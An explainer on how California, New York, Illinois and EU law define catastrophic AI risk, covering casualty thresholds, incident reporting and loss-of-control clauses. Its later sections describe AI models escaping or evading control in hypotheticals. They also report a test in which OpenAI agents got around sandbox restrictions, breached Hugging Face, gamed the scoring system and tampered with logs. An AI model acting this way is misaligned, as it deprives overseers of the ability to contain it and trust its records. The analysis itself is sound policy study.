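# Legal and policy definitions of catastrophic AI risk and loss of control

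## What a legal definition of AI catastrophe is made of

Legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk determine which large-scale harms from artificial intelligence a statute, regulation or company policy covers. They concern the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code, answer expert questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, opens with findings that list the fears behind most of these rules: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control", which roughly means an AI system operating outside human control.

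A legal definition of AI catastrophe takes effect only through the clauses that use the defined term. In SB 53, the definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which risks a company has to assess, which events it has to report to the state and which public statements can bring a fine. If AI slowly put a million Californians out of work, the harm would be grave, but it would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so developers would not have to assess it or report it to the state.

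### The main instruments

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) went further than anything since. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to write those recommendations into law. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

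New York made a similar change. In June 2025 its legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, which had its own definition of critical harm and banned the release of any model that creates an unreasonable risk of it. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, but negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier text, dropped the ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

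The same definition appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release their models nationwide.

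The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk". The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Two kinds of document that are not laws also matter. One is the scientific survey that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no policy recommendations and is not binding, but its categories are close to those lawmakers use. It puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, and the phrase "malicious uses and malfunctions" also appears in the findings in SB 53. The other is the safety framework,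 a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Who is bound | Key term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | None | Nobody; it would have bound developers of very large, costly models | Critical harm |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Statute, in effect since January 2026 | Frontier developers, above all large ones | Catastrophic risk |
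| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, rewritten March 2026 | Statute, in effect from January 2027 | Frontier developers, above all large ones | Critical harm at first, now catastrophic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Statute, in effect from January 2027; some duties from 2028 | Frontier developers, above all large ones | Catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | EU regulation; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Systemic risk |
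| International AI Safety Report | January 2025 and February 2026 | None | Nobody | Loss of control |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Various; 12 new or updated in 2025 | Voluntary in origin; California now requires them of large frontier developers | The company that publishes it | Varies; "severe harm" at OpenAI |

The last row of the table overlaps with the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a company policy about capabilities that create "new risks of severe harm". A year later the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said was meant to show how its practices line up with SB 53 and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The new document uses the EU's term, "systemic risk", and defines it to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which combines California's standard of likelihood ("foreseeable and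 material") with OpenAI's own name for the damage ("severe harm").

### The five parts

The three state laws define "catastrophic risk" using five parts, and most of the other definitions use some of them. The first is a severity threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The second is a list of ways the harm can come about: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, a cyberattack or certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The third is a causal link to the company, whose development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The fourth is a likelihood standard, which excludes remote possibilities by requiring the risk to be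 "foreseeable and material". The fifth is a set of exclusions for some risks that would otherwise qualify, such as those from information already open to the public.

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model. In the company's own tests, people with no training in chemistry used the model to plan how to make a nerve agent, and completed steps they had failed without it. The company's staff conclude that a small group could release such an agent in a railway station and kill a few hundred people. This is a catastrophic risk under the state laws because the deaths would exceed 50, a chemical weapon is on the list, the model supplies what the group lacks, and the tests make the danger foreseeable.

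Changing a single fact can take this case outside the definition. If the worst realistic outcome is 30 people killed or seriously injured, the severity threshold is not met. If the group instead used the model to plan a derailment that they carried out themselves, hundreds might still die, but no listed pathway would fit. If the model only tidied up notes written by the group's own chemist, its contribution would hardly be material. If staff can imagine the attack only by assuming a long series of improbable events, the risk probably doesn't meet the likelihood standard. If public websites already carry the same instructions in much the same form, an exclusion applies.

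A risk has to pass all of these tests, so the definition is much narrower than its headline figures suggest. Other definitions are more open-ended. SB 1047 ended its list of critical harms with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, and the EU's definition of systemic risk has no casualty figure or closed list of pathways.

### Harm, risk, incident and capability

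A harm is something that has happened to people or property, such as the deaths in the railway station, while a risk is something that may happen. In SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, "critical harm" means the damage itself, and the duties in those texts refer to the risk of it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the AI Act, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. In the state laws, the term "catastrophic risk" already includes probability, so a company can have such a risk to assess and disclose even if nobody has been hurt.

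A reportable incident is an event that has occurred and that the company must tell the authorities about. The state laws call it a "critical safety incident", and it can be far smaller than a catastrophe. Loss of control of a frontier model qualifies if it causes a single death or bodily injury. So does accessing, copying or altering a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, in effect the model itself) without authorization, if death or injury results. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also qualifies. Read literally, the statutory definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes disasters that nobody could have foreseen, so a developer would have to report such a disaster only if it fell under another heading. One kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke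 such behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first version of the RAISE Act would have required a large developer to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the present wording in all three states, a theft of weights that hurts no one is not a critical safety incident. This reduces warning time, since the theft would come before any attack. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader in other ways, covering a single death, serious harm to one person's health, and breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

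A dangerous capability, finally, is a property of the model. In the invented case, it is the model's ability to guide novices through the chemistry. Whether that ability amounts to a risk also depends on things outside the model, such as who can access it and how well the safeguards hold. Companies nonetheless organize their frameworks around capabilities because they can measure those before release. SB 53 takes a similar approach. Under it, a large developer has to set out thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the company chooses the thresholds. In the EU, capability also determines which models are subject to the strictest rules. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The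 law presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations.

### Who the state laws cover

The three states start from the foundation model, an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A weather-forecasting model would presumably not qualify, however much computing its training took. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

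An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster with that minimum capacity, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later adjustments to the model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

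A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or begins to train, a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that this excludes companies that only use, host, license or build products on other companies' models. A bank that uses a frontier model to run its payments therefore has no duties under these laws, even though the bank decides how closely to monitor the model.

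A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because the threshold is based on revenue rather than market value, a young company valued at many billions of dollars can stay below it while training some of the most powerful models. A small laboratory owned by a high-revenue company is above it from the start, because its parent's revenue counts too.

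### What developers must do

Every frontier developer in the three states must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, counted roughly from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours in all three states. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, though statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

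Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report. They must send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement about ownership, and only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

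Penalties are modest for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the other two states allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first RAISE Act had set those limits at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under them.

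None of the three laws bars a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. They require the company to describe how it handles the risk, follow its own description and tell the truth about it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this design, arguing that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to fix good rules now, so the law should first produce evidence for later ones. Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes further and requires providers of models in the systemic-risk class to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

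SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as the technology changes. The recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but they need not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk."

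## Casualty and dollar thresholds in US state laws

The three states now share a severity threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. California's lawmakers settled on it about a year after they passed SB 1047, which had used different figures. They also changed the rules for counting harm, which matter more than the figures for some disasters.

### How the figures changed

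The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), as passed in August 2024, used the phrase "mass casualties" without defining it or giving a number. Harm could also qualify by causing at least $500 million of damage, if the damage came from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own criminal conduct. The bill set no dollar threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a radiological attack that killed nobody but left a business district unusable for years could have qualified only under the catch-all for harms of "comparable severity".

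The first RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in June 2025, used a number instead of the term "mass casualties". It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". California's SB 53 had almost the same thresholds that summer. The draft covered risks of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on July 16.

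The casualty figure was 50 by the committee's next hearing on the bill, on September 11. It had probably dropped before the major amendments of September 5. Another analysis of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, already gives "more than 50 deaths" but still puts the Attorney General in charge of incident reports. The September text assigns them to the Office of Emergency Services.

Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 widened the definition, while most of the other late changes narrowed the bill. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not list or discuss the lower threshold.

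| Text | People | Money | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (passed August 2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million of damage, rising with inflation | No |
| First RAISE Act (passed June 2025) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | No |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | One "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
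| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, includes the casualty and dollar figures in both the chapter on developers' duties and the Labor Code chapter that protects whistleblowers. The whistleblower version applies to any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including models below the 10^26 training threshold. SB 53 can therefore protect an employee who raises concerns about a smaller model, even though it does not require the company to assess that model for catastrophic risk.

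The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) brought California's figures into the RAISE Act and moved the act's start to January 1, 2027, so developers will not have to comply with the earlier 100-person threshold. Summaries of the RAISE Act from 2025 that give 100 people are out of date.

The first version of the RAISE Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from the governor's signature on December 19, 2025, that day was March 19, 2026. She signed the amendment eight days later, so on a literal count the 100-person text was in force for about a week. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, instead treats the amendment as delaying enforcement until January 2027.

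Illinois lawmakers also considered bills with the older thresholds. One set the threshold for a "critical risk" at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. Another, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, kept the wording of New York's first version, with "critical harm" starting at 100 people. SB 315, which became law, uses California's figures, as did a February 2026 Illinois bill of the same name.

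### Why 50 people and $1 billion?

The statutes contain no explanation for either threshold. The legislative findings in SB 53 and in New York's amendment mention catastrophic risks without explaining how large a catastrophe has to be. The Illinois act has no findings.

The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection comes closest to explaining the figure. It describes the threshold as high and says the bill therefore captures "only the most dire situations". That is a reason for a high threshold, but it would support 50, 100 or 500 people equally well. The September analysis, written when the figure was 50, omits the remark and gives no other reason.

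Both analyses also connect the definition to advice from Governor Newsom's working group, which had urged lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk". This is the danger that foundation models add to what earlier technologies, such as search engines, already made possible. The committee's example compares a search engine that points someone to information about deadly pathogens with a frontier model that guides the person through making one. The idea helps lawmakers choose which model abilities to worry about, but not how many victims to set as a threshold, because a model might add a great deal to a danger that threatens 30 people and almost nothing to one that threatens 3,000.

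Legislatures often pick round numbers, and they have to choose some threshold. But without a stated reason for the choice, someone who thinks the casualty figure should be 20 or 500 has no official argument to answer, and a judge with a borderline case has little to go on beyond the general idea that the law is meant for dire events.

### Counting the dead and injured

The laws refer to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries count equally toward one total, so 20 deaths and serious injuries to 31 other people would meet the threshold.

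This produces some odd results. Suppose a model acting without supervision hacks into a chemical plant's controls and causes an explosion that kills 50 workers and hurts nobody else. The attack fails the casualty test, which requires more than 50 casualties. A similar attack at a second plant that kills nobody but badly burns 51 workers passes, although most people would think the first attack was worse. Neither would have met the 100-person threshold in the first RAISE Act. Under SB 1047, both would have depended on how a court interpreted "mass casualties."

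The exact casualty threshold probably matters very little before a model's release, when a developer is estimating future harm, because no method of risk assessment can tell 50 casualties from 51. It matters more after a disaster, when a company has to decide whether it must report harm from a catastrophic risk. Even then, the company would have to report a single death if loss of control of the model caused it.

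Popular descriptions of the threshold are often slightly wrong. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson's article for the news site CalMatters, gives it as the death or injury of "50 or more people", which would include the first explosion and also count minor injuries. The committee's own summaries make the bigger mistake of being too narrow. They describe catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 *deaths*, which would exclude the 51 burned workers.

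None of the three laws defines "serious injury". Nearby, the list of reportable incidents refers to "bodily injury", and the 24-hour reporting rule refers to "serious physical injury". A lawyer could argue that "serious injury" includes severe psychological harm because it omits the word "physical". But the drafters may have meant much the same thing by all three phrases.

The definition does not require the victims to live in the state, or even in the United States. New York's act does, however, apply only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

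The casualty and property damage thresholds are separate, and falling just short of one does not make the other easier to meet. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $950 million worth of property meets neither.

### What makes an incident "single"

The harm must arise "from a single incident", and none of the laws defines an incident. This requirement is best read as applying to both casualties and property damage, although the grammar also allows it to apply only to property damage, which it directly follows. The same clause introduces the list of pathways, so if it did not apply to casualties, 51 deaths would count however the model had contributed to them. The committee's analyses also apply the single-incident rule to both kinds of harm.

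The single-incident rule matters most when a disaster consists of several events. Suppose a model acting on its own attacks the computer systems of ten hospitals over ten days, and 40 patients die at each. The total is 400 deaths, eight times the threshold of 50. But if each attack counts as a separate incident, none causes more than 50 deaths, so the harm does not meet the definition of catastrophic.

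The drafting history supports this strict reading. The July draft of SB 53 covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and ten attacks by one model look very much like a course of conduct. Lawmakers then removed "scheme, or course of conduct". A court could reasonably infer that they wanted to exclude harm that adds up over a series of events.

There is also a good argument for counting all 400 deaths together. The laws describe the incident by what the model does, and the listed conduct includes evading the control of its developer or user. If the model escaped once and then attacked all ten hospitals, the escape could be the single incident from which all the deaths arose. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, also directs that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which gives a California court some reason to prefer this broader reading.

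Whether attacks on several hospitals count as one incident may well depend on the facts. If one escaped copy of a model attacks a list of hospitals one after another, it makes sense to treat the escape as the incident. If ten unconnected criminals each direct a copy of the same model to attack a different hospital, there are more plausibly ten incidents, even if the same weakness in the model's safeguards made them all possible. This distinction is uncomfortable for a developer, because the weakness it should have fixed is the same in both cases.

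The hospital case would have been much easier under the older texts. The first RAISE Act had no single-incident rule, so 400 deaths would have passed its threshold of 100 if the developer's use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled them. SB 1047 expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, and 400 deaths are surely mass casualties. The current laws have a lower casualty threshold than the first RAISE Act, but they may not cover a disaster that it would have covered.

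Theft raises the same problem for dollar thresholds. A model that steals $200,000 from each of 10,000 small companies takes $2 billion in total. People would naturally call that a single incident if the model emptied all the accounts in one automated operation over a weekend. But if it picked out and deceived one company after another for a year, the thefts may legally count as 10,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

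The wording limits the number of events that start the harm, but not how long the harm lasts or how far it spreads. If terrorists release a pathogen once and it kills people in several countries over six months, the deaths can still meet the test because they all arise from the same release.

### Property, lost income and share prices

The laws count "damage to, or loss of, property" and define property as "tangible or intangible property". That includes buildings and machines, and presumably also things like software, data and money in a bank account.

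The first RAISE Act and the July draft of SB 53 referred instead to "rights in money or property". This phrase more clearly covers a person who was owed money and can no longer collect it. SB 1047 used the broadest wording, since most of its dollar tests counted "damage" without requiring that it be to property. It is unclear whether California's lawmakers meant to narrow the test when they changed the phrase. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection uses the new wording where it sets out the bill's definitions, but uses "rights in money or property" in its commentary. The committee may have thought the phrases meant the same thing, or it may have copied the passage from July without updating it.

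Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a payment network and shuts it down for three days, costing shops $600 million in sales and ruining $300 million worth of equipment and data. Even if all $900 million counts, the loss is below the $1 billion threshold for property damage. The outage would not have qualified under the first RAISE Act either. SB 1047, which had a $500 million threshold, would probably have covered it, because the bill's definition of critical infrastructure included systems whose failure would have a "debilitating effect" on economic security in California.

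If all the losses double, the outage costs $1.8 billion, of which $1.2 billion is lost sales and $600 million is ruined equipment and data. It then meets the $1 billion threshold only if lost sales count as loss of property. On an ordinary understanding they don't, because a shop doesn't own the money that customers might have spent there. That leaves $600 million, which is not enough. There would be a stronger case for counting payments that customers had already made but that the attack wiped out before they reached the shops.

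In all three states, a loss in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as damage to or loss of property. The first RAISE Act lacked this rule, but New York later gave it a separate section. The committee lists it among the exemptions added to SB 53 as the bill changed to address opposition. In the version of Illinois's SB 315 that one chamber sent to the other, the rule appears among the penalty provisions but is worded to apply to the whole act.

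Suppose a model autonomously attacks a large bank. The attack destroys records and equipment worth $200 million, and shares across the banking industry lose $20 billion in value as investors panic. Only the $200 million counts, so the attack falls far short of the property threshold. Without the equity rule, a lawyer could argue that shares are intangible property and that the attack damaged them.

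There are sensible reasons for such a rule, although the committee does not state them. Prices that fall in a panic may recover within days. Counting these falls could also count the same loss twice, because a company that loses a $600 million factory may see its market value fall by a similar amount. But people who have to sell their shares before prices recover lose real money, and an attacker might be trying to cause such a panic.

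The rule excludes only losses in the *value* of equity. If a model steals $2 billion worth of shares from brokerage accounts, the owners have lost the shares themselves, and that should count as a loss of property. The rule doesn't mention bonds or cryptocurrencies. Someone could argue that a collapse in their prices counts because lawmakers excluded only equity, but it is far from obvious that a fall in an asset's price is "damage" to the asset.

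### Inflation and the yearly review

SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year from January 2026, using California's consumer price index and rounding to the nearest $100. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws have no such clause. If inflation is 3 percent a year, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money, whereas SB 1047's $500 million threshold would have risen to about $672 million. The present laws will therefore become slightly broader each year, as the same physical damage costs more.

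California's yearly review of definitions covers the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. In the review, the Department of Technology must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell in advance if the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only advise the Legislature, whereas the July draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of "large developer" by regulation.

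New York and Illinois set broader terms for their reviews. Starting January 1, 2028, the office that administers New York's act must publish a yearly report that includes any "recommended updates" to the act. The Illinois agency must do the same starting January 1, 2029. Either body could recommend a different casualty figure, an inflation adjustment or a definition of "single incident", but the state's legislature would still have to vote on any change to the text.

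## Clauses on models that act unsupervised or evade control

Two of the pathways listed in the state laws cover harm that a model causes by its own conduct, rather than by helping someone build a weapon. One is unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and the other is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

### Cyberattacks and crimes without supervision

The unsupervised-crime clause applies when a model, acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", commits a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, theft includes "theft by false pretense", so the clause covers a model that tricks people out of their savings as well as one that takes money directly from their accounts.

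By borrowing from criminal law, the drafters avoided having to describe every harmful act, but they included only four crimes and left out arson, kidnapping and vandalism. Suppose a model that runs a warehouse's heating system deliberately overheats it at night, burning down the building and $2 billion worth of goods. This is hardly a cyberattack, because the model had permission to use the heating system, and a human who did the same would be guilty of arson, which is not on the list.

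The earlier bills would have covered the fire. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) included any crime in the state's Penal Code that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", as well as soliciting or aiding such a crime. The first version of the RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied the same mental states to crimes under New York's penal law.

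The three texts also differ on how little supervision there has to be. SB 1047 required only that the model act with "limited" human oversight, intervention or supervision. If an engineer glanced at a summary once a day while a model drained thousands of bank accounts, SB 1047 would have applied because the oversight was limited, but under the present laws the developer could argue that the daily check was meaningful. The first RAISE Act required only that there be "no meaningful human intervention", so the theft would still have met the definition if an engineer had watched all of it and done nothing.

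The supervising human can also be a criminal, because the clause doesn't specify whose oversight counts. At a California hearing in August 2026, Kyla Guru of the AI company Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model to spy on 30 organizations, and that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work (CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). If members of such a group choose the targets and approve the main steps, their supervision is probably meaningful, and the clause does not cover the attack however much damage it does. The clause probably does cover the attack if they give the model one order and leave it to work alone.

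This result is strange because a closely supervised attack is at least as dangerous as an unsupervised one. SB 1047 avoided this problem for attacks on critical infrastructure by covering both attacks that a model conducted and attacks for which a model gave "precise instructions".

### Crimes that require intent

Murder generally requires malice, roughly an intent to kill or an extreme disregard for life, and theft generally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI model can intend anything, and the state laws contain no rule for deciding. They refer only to what the conduct would have been if a human had committed it.

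Suppose an unsupervised model that controls a hospital's drug pumps confuses two units of measurement and gives 60 patients fatal doses. A court could consider a human who made the same mistake, who might be guilty of manslaughter but not of murder, so the clause would not apply. Or the court could look only at the outward act and assume the mental state that murder requires, reasoning that no machine could otherwise meet the test. But this reading would turn every fatal accident into a murder, even though lawmakers wrote "murder" rather than "killing".

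Courts would do better to infer a model's purpose from what it did, as juries do with people. If a model switched off the pumps' alarms before changing the doses, a court would have much more reason to find that it intended to kill than if it had mixed up its units. The model's written reasoning might also help, although it isn't always an accurate account of why the model acted.

On this approach, the 60 accidental deaths fall outside the clause, even though the findings in SB 53 list "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 might have covered them because it required only gross negligence. The first RAISE Act also accepted gross negligence, but 60 deaths are below its threshold of 100 people. A court would still have had to decide what gross negligence means for a machine.

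The clause may be easier to apply to cyberattacks, because it lists them separately from the crimes and so does not obviously require a guilty mind. Guru told the hearing that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open, and the organizations' names resembled those of the invented targets. She said the models treated the break-ins as part of the exercise. A human tester who made that mistake would have a good defense to a hacking charge, but most people would still call the break-ins cyberattacks.

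### What counts as control

None of the three laws defines "control". It could mean that a model stays within limits on what it can access, that it follows instructions, or that people can stop it. SB 1047 addressed the third by requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model's training and of every copy they controlled. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that loss of control has "technical and legal meanings". He said the relevant factors include whether the model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain its actions.

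A model can be under control in one sense and not in another. A model that escapes a restricted network to finish an assigned task has broken a limit, but it is still pursuing the assigned goal, and its developer may be able to switch it off. "Evading" describes this case well because the model got around a restriction, but it poorly describes Anthropic's three break-ins, where people had failed to put the restriction in place. Guru stressed that the model "did not break out of a sandbox", an isolated environment for running tests.

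The phrase "developer or user" is hard to apply when the two disagree. Suppose a power company orders a model to cut the electricity to a district where a damaged line is starting fires. The model refuses because its developer trained it never to cut power to homes, and 60 people die. Since the clause says "or", evading the user's control should count even though the model obeyed its developer. This result is reasonable because the user badly needed control.

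The clauses are less clear when a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's safety rules. The developer has lost control of the model, but arguably the user did the evading. If that user then closely supervises the model as it attacks a hospital network, there is also meaningful human oversight, so neither clause would clearly apply even if a hundred patients died.

In another respect, the evading-control clause is very broad, because it does not require a crime. If an escaped model copies itself onto a hospital's computers and slows them down so badly that 60 patients die, the deaths count whether or not a human who did the same would be guilty of murder. The first RAISE Act required developers to test for evasion of control, but harm counted only if it came from a CBRN weapon or a crime.

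An escape that hurts nobody can be evidence of a catastrophic risk, since it may make a worse escape foreseeable, though it is not such a risk in itself. SB 53 requires large developers to address in their safety frameworks the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when they use it internally. A developer might therefore have to include a harmless escape in its next summary of risks from internal use, even if it doesn't have to report the escape as an incident.

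### Which incidents developers must report

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had similar lists of reportable incidents. The current laws replaced those lists with the "critical safety incident", which usually requires that someone has been hurt.

| Event | SB 1047 and first RAISE Act | Present state laws |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts on its own, not at a user's request | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it amounts to a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
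| Theft or escape of model weights | Reportable on the same condition | Theft is reportable if death or bodily injury results; escape is not listed separately |
| Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Reportable on the same condition | Not listed |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Not listed separately | Reportable without injury if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit deception |

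If a frontier model escapes control and injures someone, the developer has to report it, even if the injury is as minor as a broken finger. The developer does not have to report an escape that hurts no one but destroys $900 million worth of equipment, just short of the catastrophe threshold, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the last row describes.

California's lawmakers chose this rule deliberately. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the final Assembly vote, lists a late amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The New York State Senate (2026) then copied the narrower list. A press release on the California Senate's website gives "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident without mentioning injury, which makes the reporting duty sound broader than it is.

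The injury requirement fits poorly with the purpose of reporting. According to SB 53's findings, reports should help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Those capabilities can appear long before anyone gets hurt. A harmless escape from a test can reveal the same weakness as a fatal one, because whether an escape kills people may depend only on what the model happens to reach.

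One argument for requiring injury is that it is fairly easy to establish. Another is that models get around restrictions in tests often enough that a duty to report every instance could overwhelm a small state office. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But the older texts also left out some incidents, since they covered only those that increased the risk of critical harm. That test relies on the developer's judgment, however, and a developer has reasons to judge its own incidents leniently.

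### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing how well two models could find and exploit software weaknesses, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which drove most of the activity, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

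The models ran as many separate agents, each working on its own task in a sandbox. The agents got around the restrictions on internet access, exchanged information on an improvised message board and searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13. Agents ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data.

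Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, connected it to the breach the next day and disclosed the connection publicly on July 21. It then let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Agents also spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system, and some tried to tamper with logs. None of these accounts mentions a death or injury.

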